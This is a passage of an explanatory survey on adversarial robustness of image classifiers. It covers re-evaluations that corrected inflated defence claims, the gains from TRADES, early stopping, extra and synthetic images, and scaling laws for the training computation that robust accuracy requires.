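| ClusTR | 91.03 | 74.04 | 0.00 |

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020) introduced ClusTR in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*. It trains a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation, and its strongest version adds a form of adversarial training that needs little computation. The 74.04% was its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with 10 random restarts. Alfarra and colleagues also built an adaptive attack against their own training objective, which reduced the figure to 66.52%, a drop they described as marginal. AutoAttack then reduced it to 0%. In a 2021 revision, they limited their claim to robustness against PGD.

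JARN (Chan, Tay and colleagues, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, 2019) trains a network so that its gradient with respect to an image looks like the image itself. The hidden-space method (*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) keeps the network's internal representations of different classes far apart, and the paper claimed to beat all existing defences "by a large margin". Manifold regularization (Jin and Rinard, *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) penalises a network for responding differently to randomly chosen points near the same image. The leaderboard lists this paper under an earlier title, so the 40% may describe a later network than the one that scored 1.35%.

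Adversarially trained networks tend to have internal features and gradients that make sense to people. The teams behind ClusTR and JARN both reasoned that training for those features directly would produce robustness, but the AutoAttack results show that a network trained this way can have them and still be as easy to fool as one with no defence.

### Can a defence overfit to AutoAttack?

AutoAttack is public and does not change, so developers can unintentionally end up with defences that withstand it without being robust. A team that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will favour any design that happens to make its four attacks fail. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one, and Croce and colleagues invite outside adaptive attacks on leaderboard networks partly to prevent this kind of overfitting. Tramèr and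 colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace an adaptive attack.

The risk that published figures are too high seems small for conventional networks. The late-2020 table marks five networks whose developers had used a slightly stronger set of attacks than AutoAttack. Their figures were 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of at most six images out of 10,000. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they had an incentive to report the higher number.

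The errors are larger for networks with unusual components: about 2 points for MeanSparse, 7 for the late-2021 network whose score fell below 65%, and 11 for k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to destroy useful gradients.

A much larger error was found in 2024. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which the paper described as 5 and 9 points above the best previous results.

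Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small random shifts added to each copy. It also makes separate predictions from several of its internal layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected. A voting rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. The researchers showed that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise, such as features of the attacker's target class, and took this as evidence that the defence was real.

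Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the version without adversarial training from the published code. They first checked the original attack by modifying the network so that every test image was certain to have a harmful change nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the real network was robust. They then measured the network under AutoAttack and under adaptive attacks:

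| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Strongest adaptive attacks combined | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Much of the apparent robustness came from masking by the CrossMax rule and from the random noise. Even plain PGD was a more effective attack than AutoAttack when it ran for enough steps. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images for each dataset, so the figure of 10.9% could easily be off by 3 points or more, but that is far less than the 51-point drop. The attacks also produced some changes that people could recognise, so recognisable changes are not evidence of robustness.

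The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error, a bug that let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug. The figures above come from the corrected version, which also includes results from a second team that tested the defence independently.

RobustBench's rules would have excluded this defence because it uses random noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore used AutoAttack on a kind of network for which Croce and colleagues do not trust it. Their result shows how inaccurate AutoAttack can be on networks outside those rules, but it is not evidence of similar errors among the networks on the leaderboard. The versions behind the 72% and 78% figures are still unverified, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them for Zhang and colleagues to test.

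### How the corrections change the trend

The inflated claims distort any history of robust accuracy that relies on the original papers. For CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity rule, the best published claims in the sources above compare with the corrected record as follows:

| By the end of | Highest claim (%) | Corrected record (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 68.7 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | 68.7 | 65.87 |
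| 2024 | about 78 | 73.71 |

The table leaves out ClusTR's 74.04%, which is still higher than any score on the leaderboard, because its developers had already lowered that figure with their own adaptive attack. Other papers may have made higher claims, so the middle column is a lower bound on what a reader of the original papers would have believed.

By the published figures, robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in 2019 and not at all in 2020. The corrected record rose by 15.49 points in 2019 and another 6.34 in 2020. Most of the apparent stall in 2020 came from better testing. The network that set the record in October 2020 had a published score of 65.87%, which AutoAttack matched to within 0.01 points. That score was lower than the one published for a 2019 network whose true robust accuracy was at most 36.45%.

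The distortion is greatest when a chart mixes early claims with later AutoAttack scores. Robust accuracy then seems to have risen by only 5 points in five years, from the 68.7% claimed in 2019 to 73.71% in 2024, but the corrected rise is 14.18 points. The gap between the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy is also distorted. On corrected figures it narrowed from 39.84 to 25.79 points, but using the 2019 claim makes the starting gap only 30.67 points.

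## What raised robust accuracy?

Most of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018 came from stopping adversarial training at the right moment, training on many more images and using larger networks. Changes to the training loss added about one percentage point. These gains added to those from adversarial training itself, which had already given the network from Mądry and colleagues a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

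### The TRADES loss

The first improvement seemed to come from a new loss. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a network's robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images the network mislabels without an attack. Boundary error is the share it labels correctly but that an attacker can push across the boundary into another class. The 2018 network had a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%, which add up to its robust error of 55.96%.

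Their loss, called TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta, x_k, y_k) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_k)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_k+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives to image $x$. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$ measures how far one list of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they match. PGD searches for the permitted change that makes the two lists differ most, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the difference counts. (Zhang, Xing and colleagues write $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.)

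Suppose a network with two classes gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term, the loss on the original image, is about 0.11, and the difference between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.23. Multiplying that difference by a $\beta$ of 6 makes the second term about 1.36, so training mostly pushes the network to give the two images similar probabilities.

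Raising $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured this on a small network, using PGD with 20 steps as the attack:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

They then trained a larger network, with the same design as the one from Mądry and colleagues, and set $\beta$ to 6. It kept 56.61% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.04% for the older network. AutoAttack later gave 53.08% and 44.04%, confirming a lead of about nine points, but most of that lead did not come from the loss.

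### Robust overfitting and early stopping

An ordinary network usually keeps improving on test images, or at least gets no worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 passes through the training set. Robust error on test images was 43.2% shortly after the first cut but rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

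They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Under the l-infinity rule, robust error rose between its lowest point and the end of training from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet.

The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the parameters from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES under the same kind of attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

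Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at the test images, which flatters the result slightly. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, avoided this by choosing it on separate images. They compared three losses on the same network, with 28 layers and 36 million parameters, under a set of attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack:

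| Loss | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 images only (%) | Robust accuracy with 500,000 extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| MART | 51.93 | 58.25 |

TRADES therefore gains about one point when both methods stop early. Repeated runs of the original method varied by about a quarter of a point, so the gain is probably real. MART, a 2020 loss that treats correctly and incorrectly labelled images differently, helped only without the extra images and tended to cause mild gradient masking. One large MART network scored 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack and 60.63% under the stronger set of attacks.

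Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or altering the training images at random. Of the remedies used alone, only training on additional unlabelled images beat early stopping, although its results varied widely from one training pass to the next.

### Unlabelled photographs

Robust overfitting suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for adversarial training. More images are easy to collect but slow to label by hand. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) avoided labelling by hand. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They then trained a second network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss.

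The method works because an ordinary classifier is already accurate on unaltered images, so most of the labels it assigns, called pseudo-labels, are right. The second term of the TRADES loss needs no label, since it only compares the network's outputs on two versions of one image.

Carmon and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, against 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network. Under AutoAttack, a later test, the figures were 59.53% and 53.08%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%, whereas a higher $\beta$ would have lowered it. The new network had fewer layers than the old one, so network size does not explain the gain. Ordinary training on the same images produced a clean accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of zero, so the images raised robust accuracy only when combined with attacks during training.

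True labels would have added little over pseudo-labels. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues replaced them with the real labels and gained at most one point. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and adding unlabelled images gave them more than 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given.

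The cleanest measurement of what extra images contribute comes from two networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020. Both are WideResNet-70-16 networks, which have 70 layers and 267 million parameters, and only one was trained on the extra photographs. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench gives them robust accuracies of 65.87% and 57.14%. Gowal and colleagues made the same comparison in two other settings:

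| Test | Without extra images (%) | With extra images (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 57.14 | 65.87 | 8.73 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 74.50 | 80.53 | 6.03 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 30.03 | 36.88 | 6.85 |

### Synthetic images

In 2021 researchers began to replace the extra photographs with synthetic images from generative models. Many of these were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

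*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used generative models trained only on the original training set. Its best CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%, 8.96 points above the 57.14% network and slightly above the 65.87% network trained with 500,000 real photographs. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose 3.29 points to 33.49%.

Images derived from the same 50,000 photographs can still improve robustness, because a robust network must give stable answers in the neighbourhood of each image and every new image supplies another neighbourhood to train on. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, improved robustness.

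In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues gave three conditions that together are enough for generated images to help:

- The ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces images that happen to fool that classifier.
- The generator produces realistic images often enough.

The third condition is a matter of image quality, which researchers usually measure by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. The FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

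$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

If the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance, the FID is 0. For the diffusion model EDM, Bartoldson and colleagues measured an FID of 35.54 with 5 cleaning steps, 6.79 with 7, 2.48 with 10 and 1.82 with 20. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65.

They trained networks on images of different quality and fitted a formula to the results. In the formula, when the images are poor, each additional image reduces the loss by less, and some of the loss remains no matter how many images they add.

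Better image generators produced the next record. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on images from EDM, and their best network, another WideResNet-70-16, reached 70.69% robust accuracy. They also found that large numbers of synthetic images nearly eliminate robust overfitting. Without synthetic images, their networks peaked after about 87 of 400 passes through the training set. With 20 million synthetic images, they peaked at the end of training, and training for too short a time lowered robust accuracy because the network had not finished learning.

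### Network size and design

Larger networks are more robust when adversarially trained, but the gain is small relative to the increase in size. In 2020 experiments by Gowal and colleagues, going from 36 million to 186 million parameters raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.80% to 52.91% without extra training data.

Two changes that needed fewer resources also helped. One was weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the final network. Without extra images, it raised robust accuracy about as much as TRADES did. The other was a different activation function, the operation a network applies to each internal value between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone, so its slope jumps at zero. One explanation for its weakness is that this jump makes it harder for the attack used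 in training to find harmful changes. Gowal and colleagues got the best results with SiLU, a smooth alternative.

A smooth activation function does not always raise robust accuracy, though. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained the same small network with six activation functions and tested each version with AutoAttack's forms of PGD. Robust accuracy was 47.77% with ReLU, 48.54% with SiLU and 49.12% with GELU, another smooth function, but only 46.65% with ELU, which is also smooth.

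Peng and colleagues set the late-2023 record by redesigning the network that Wang and colleagues had used. Among other changes, they added modules that measure the average strength of each channel (a grid of values that responds to one pattern across the image) and amplify or damp the channel accordingly. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the redesign raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%, a gain of 38 of the 10,000 test images, which was much smaller than the gain from the extra training images.

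### MeanSparse: editing a trained network

Amini and colleagues tried to improve networks after training. They reasoned that the values a channel takes most often carry little information about the label, so small variations around its average are of more use to an attacker than to the classifier. MeanSparse removes those variations. It passes the training images through the network once, which takes less than two minutes on CIFAR-10, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel. It then inserts this operation before each activation function:

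$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, every value from 0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0.3. A value of 0.45 does not change. On the network that set the now-withdrawn 75.28% record, the operation lowered clean accuracy only from 93.68% to 93.63%.

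The output is constant inside the blocked range, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients and ran two tests to check whether the gain was real. They ran both on a small network with about 50% accuracy under ordinary PGD-type attacks, not on the record network.

The first test used the gradient-free Square Attack, and accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with $\alpha$ at 0.20. But the unmodified network was 8 percentage points more accurate under Square Attack than under AutoAttack's versions of PGD, so resisting Square Attack is weak evidence of resistance to the strongest attack.

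The second was an adaptive attack, a 50-step PGD with a penalty for changing any feature that MeanSparse would block. The penalty steers the attack towards features that can still affect the output. It made little difference:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy under ordinary PGD (%) | Lowest accuracy under the adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No MeanSparse | 51.56 | 51.56 |
| 0.20 | 53.89 | 53.56 |
| 0.35 | 55.50 | 55.26 |

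The penalty does not restore the missing gradient, so the attack gets no signal that pushing a blocked feature out of the blocked range could do harm. The BPDA attack that later corrected MeanSparse's scores does get that signal, and under it the four MeanSparse record networks scored between 0.4 and 0.7 points below the networks they were built from. On this evidence, MeanSparse added no robustness to any of them.

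### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the largest gains came with new network designs, but those networks also differed from the old ones in size, training and starting point. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, list three adversarially trained networks side by side:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
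| ResNet-50 | 63.99 | 34.96 |
| Swin-B | 76.86 | 56.16 |
| Swin-L | 78.53 | 59.56 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The other two, from Liu and colleagues, are Swin transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another inside small windows. Swin-L is a larger version of Swin-B, so the 3.40-point gap between them comes mostly from size. The 21.20-point gap between ResNet-50 and Swin-B has several possible causes, including the difference in design and the use of pretraining, which means starting adversarial training from a network that has already learned to label ordinary images.

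An experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues helps explain why network design matters. They trained a Swin-B without attacking any images, adding to the ordinary loss a penalty on the size of its gradient with respect to the image, so that small changes to the image would have little immediate effect on the loss. This network had a robust accuracy of 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for an adversarially trained one. When they applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy hardly rose. With smooth GELU activations instead, the network was almost as robust as an adversarially trained version. The penalty worked well on the ResNet-50 only with smooth activations, which Swin transformers have by default, although earlier work had found that such activations bring only small gains in adversarial training.

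Many modern networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Another design change, the convolutional stem, replaces this step with a few layers of small, overlapping filters. Singh and colleagues trained networks with this stem in 2023, but Swin-L's robust accuracy of 59.56% remained the record until December of that year.

The AdvXL network's lead over the earlier ImageNet record cannot be divided between data and size, because its developers increased both at once.

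### How many points came from each source?

Five steps make up the 29.67-point rise in the CIFAR-10 record:

| Robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 44.04 to 53.08 | 9.04 | TRADES loss and early stopping |
| 53.08 to 59.53 | 6.45 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs |
| 59.53 to 65.87 | 6.34 | Larger network, weight averaging, SiLU |
| 65.87 to 70.69 | 4.82 | Synthetic images and other training changes, same network size |
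| 70.69 to 73.71 | 3.02 | Larger network and 300 million synthetic images |

The loss accounts for about 1 point of the first step, judging by the comparison that Gowal and colleagues made with early stopping on both sides. Early stopping probably accounts for the other 8, which agrees well with the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues measured. (The 53.08% network also faced a slightly smaller perturbation limit, which helped it a little.)

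Additional images account for roughly 11 points if we attribute only the second and fourth steps to them, and for up to 14 if we also attribute all of the last step. Network size and training details account for 6 to 9. Neither post-processing nor the redesign by Peng and colleagues contributed to the 73.71% network, which Bartoldson and colleagues built on the older WideResNet design.

No exact division is possible, because the gains depend on one another. The 2020 experiments by Gowal and colleagues show by how much:

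| Training recipe | CIFAR-10 images only (%) | With extra photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 36 million parameters | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| Best recipe, 267 million parameters | 57.20 | 65.88 |

The photographs alone added 7.54 points of robust accuracy and the better recipe alone added 5.29, which sum to 12.83. Together they added 13.97. The extra 1.14 points came from combining them, since a larger network makes better use of more images.

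The gains from early stopping and extra data overlap much more. A network trained on 20 million synthetic images hardly overfits, so early stopping helps little. If researchers had had those images in 2018, they might have credited them with most of the 8 points now credited to early stopping. Extra images would then explain about two-thirds to three-quarters of the whole rise in robust accuracy.

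The 2025 vision transformer from Wu and colleagues beat the 2024 record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.26 points, using a design change that had already raised it on ImageNet.

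## What does each further point of robust accuracy cost in computation?

Near the current record on CIFAR-10, each further point of robust accuracy takes about 2.5 times as much training computation, and this factor grows as accuracy rises. The network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy took about four million times as much computation to train as an ordinary network with similar clean accuracy. The attack run in each training step accounts for only a factor of nine. Most of the rest comes from using a much larger network and many more images.

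### Why a ten-step attack makes training nine times as costly

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. In an ordinary training step, a forward pass computes the network's output for an image. A backward pass then works back from the loss to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the whole step takes about as many operations as three forward passes.

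Bartoldson and colleagues used the same unit to count the cost of an adversarial training step with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss:

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with one forward and one backward pass | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
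| Backward pass covering both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

A backward pass inside the attack takes only one unit, because the attack needs the gradient for the image and not for the parameters. The total of 27 is nine times the 3 units of ordinary training. Reusing the first clean output would save one unit. With $K$ attack steps, the same count gives the equivalent of $2K+7$ forward passes for TRADES and $2K+3$ for the original loss of Mądry and colleagues. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which reported the first adversarial training with PGD on ImageNet, uses a simpler estimate, multiplying the ordinary training time by the number of attack steps.

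Using fewer attack steps avoids most of this computation, but it can leave the network without robustness. A network trained with a one-step attack sometimes resists that attack but has no resistance to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain one-step training at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit gave a clean accuracy of 84.89% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The best one-step method in that comparison reached 42.43% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had reached 50.80% with a multi-step attack on a network of the same design, though their training differed in other ways too. On a smaller network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for ten-step training and 43.48% for a one-step method called ZeroGrad.

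Developers use fewer attack steps on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained its networks against only two, so each training step takes two to four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's performance to its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the quality of the synthetic images as an additional variable.

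They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on images from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Four of these settings supplied sets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and the other three supplied up to 30 million. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the fit measures the value of new images rather than repeated ones. The experiments covered 233 combinations of network and image set and used over $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

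For each run they measured the loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, and then fitted this formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from the network's limited size, and it shrinks as the network grows. The second comes from the limited number of images. $E'$ is what remains however large both become. (The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the attack's step size and the TRADES weight, which have the same letters.) Image quality enters through two of the terms:

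$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$ and $\beta=0.23$. For the 316-million-parameter network trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561, which add up to 0.731. More than three-quarters of the loss is therefore in the term that neither size nor data can reduce. A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts loss into accuracy:

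$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For a loss of 0.731 this gives 71.0%. AutoAttack scores are about a point lower than accuracies under this PGD attack.

The computation for a training run follows a simple rule, which was never more than 1% off in these experiments:

$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

The constant is large because a WideResNet slides small filters across the image, using each parameter at many positions. One forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, so 27 passes take about 7,800. The usual constant for ordinary language model training is 6. Training the 316-million-parameter network on 100 million images takes 7822 × 316 million × 100 million, or about $2.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs.

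A fixed budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$, so a larger network means fewer images. Choosing the split that minimises the loss gives

$$N^* \propto \mathrm{FLOPs}^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto \mathrm{FLOPs}^{0.52}$$

With ten times the computation, the best network is $10^{0.48}\approx 3.0$ times as large and should train on $10^{0.52}\approx 3.3$ times as many images, which is close to the even split that works best for language models. When the images are poor, a larger share of the added computation should go to enlarging the network. A simpler fit to the experiments with poor images (an FID of 35.54) gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images.

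### What the laws revealed about earlier records

By this rule, the network that held the record in mid-2023, with 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. It had 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats, which took $2.1\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that the best network for the same amount of computation would have 79 million parameters and train on about 340 million images. They trained that network, and it reached 71.59%. In another run, they matched the old record with 20% less training computation. Halving a network from its best size adds only about 10% to the training computation needed to reach the same loss, so developers can get a faster classifier with little extra training.

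Their record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. By the FLOPs rule, its training took $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, 6.8 times as many as the 79-million-parameter network's, and its robust accuracy was 2.12 points higher. The factor of 2.5 per point comes from this comparison.

The price rises because extra computation can reduce only part of the loss. With the best split, that part shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{FLOPs}^{-0.117}$, so ten times the computation removes about 24% of it. For images with an FID of 1.65, the fitted constants give these budgets:

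| Accuracy under 40-step PGD (%) | Computation needed (FLOPs) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $1\times10^{20}$ | |
| 72 | $4\times10^{20}$ | 4 times |
| 74 | $2\times10^{21}$ | 5 times |
| 76 | $1\times10^{22}$ | 7 times |
| 78 | $2\times10^{23}$ | 13 times |
| 80 | $7\times10^{24}$ | 40 times |
| 82 | $5\times10^{27}$ | 760 times |

The published constants are rounded, so the last rows could be off by a factor of ten.

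### The 90% ceiling and the 10³⁰ estimate

The constant term in the formula limits how high robust accuracy can go. Even with a network of unlimited size and unlimited training images of perfect quality (an FID of 0), the loss would be 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of 89.8%. With an FID of 1.65, the limit is 83.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about what people scored in a small test on the attacked images.

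They estimated that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs to match people, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the GPUs that were then among the fastest. The conversion is roughly right if the GPUs run at peak speed. 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs is $2.4\times10^{15}$ GPU-seconds, which implies $4.2\times10^{14}$ operations per second for each GPU. Nvidia's H100, one of the two chips they named, has a peak of about $4.9\times10^{14}$ in the number format they assumed, and at that speed the job would take about 2,600 years. Training seldom runs near a chip's peak, so 3,000 years is probably an underestimate.

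The figure of $10^{30}$ FLOPs is about 700 million times the computation behind the record network and 25 million times their estimate for Llama 7B, an early language model from Meta. It is much less certain than the conversion, because near the ceiling a tiny change in accuracy corresponds to an enormous change in computation. With perfect images, the rounded constants give 88% at about $10^{28}$ FLOPs and 89% at about $10^{31}$. If the true ceiling were one point higher or lower, the estimate would move by a factor of a thousand or more, so it is best read as the region where the curve is almost flat. By the same constants, the average human score of 90.46% is slightly above the ceiling, so no amount of computation would reach it.

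### A gloomier law from 320 smaller networks

A few months earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had found that extra computation bought even less. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the activation function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, from 1 to 10. Some networks also trained on one million synthetic images. They divided the range of computation into 19 bands, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

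$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \mathrm{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions had an exponent of 0.95, so ten times the computation would multiply emissions by almost nine.

Taken literally, this law implies that going from 60% to 70% takes several million times the computation. But the 70.69% network had already passed 70% earlier in 2023, with only about five times the computation of the largest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues. It also trained on 50 million synthetic images instead of one million. Their exponent therefore measures how accuracy rises with computation when the supply of images hardly grows. They partly recognized this, finding that accuracy rose faster with computation among the networks that used synthetic images, and they recommended more work on extra data.

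Their results also show that robust accuracy depends heavily on details of training. They copied a published recipe that had reached 63.58% robust accuracy but got 59.92%, even after checking their code repeatedly. The best of all 320 networks reached 60.14%. A single large run took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, so they trained each network once and could not give confidence intervals.

### ImageNet

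The AdvXL network, which reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, took far less computation to train than its size suggests. Its developers trained it in two stages, a long one with small images and a weak attack, then a short one with full-size images and a stronger attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* measures the effect of each saving on a smaller transformer. Shrinking the images in the long stage from 224 pixels wide to 112 cut that stage's computation by 75%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step in that stage instead of three halved the remaining computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%.

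The 71.0% network trained on 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336, according to notes Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) published with the code. Training used two attack steps in the 84-pixel stage and three in the later stages.

The network has about one billion parameters and cuts each image into patches 14 pixels wide, so an 84-pixel image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each patch. At $2K+3$ forward passes per training step, a rough estimate for the whole schedule is $3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, nine-tenths of it on the 84-pixel images. This is only about twice the computation used to train the 73.71% network on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. Training on all the images at 224 pixels with three attack steps would have taken more than eight times as much.

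### The cost of clean accuracy

Training an ordinary network to a similar clean accuracy takes seconds. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, published three training programs, the slowest of which takes 46.3 seconds on one A100 GPU. They compare with the two efficient adversarially trained networks as follows:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training computation (FLOPs) |
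|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, fastest | 94.01 | not tested | $3.6\times10^{14}$ |
| Jordan, middle | 95.01 | not tested | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |
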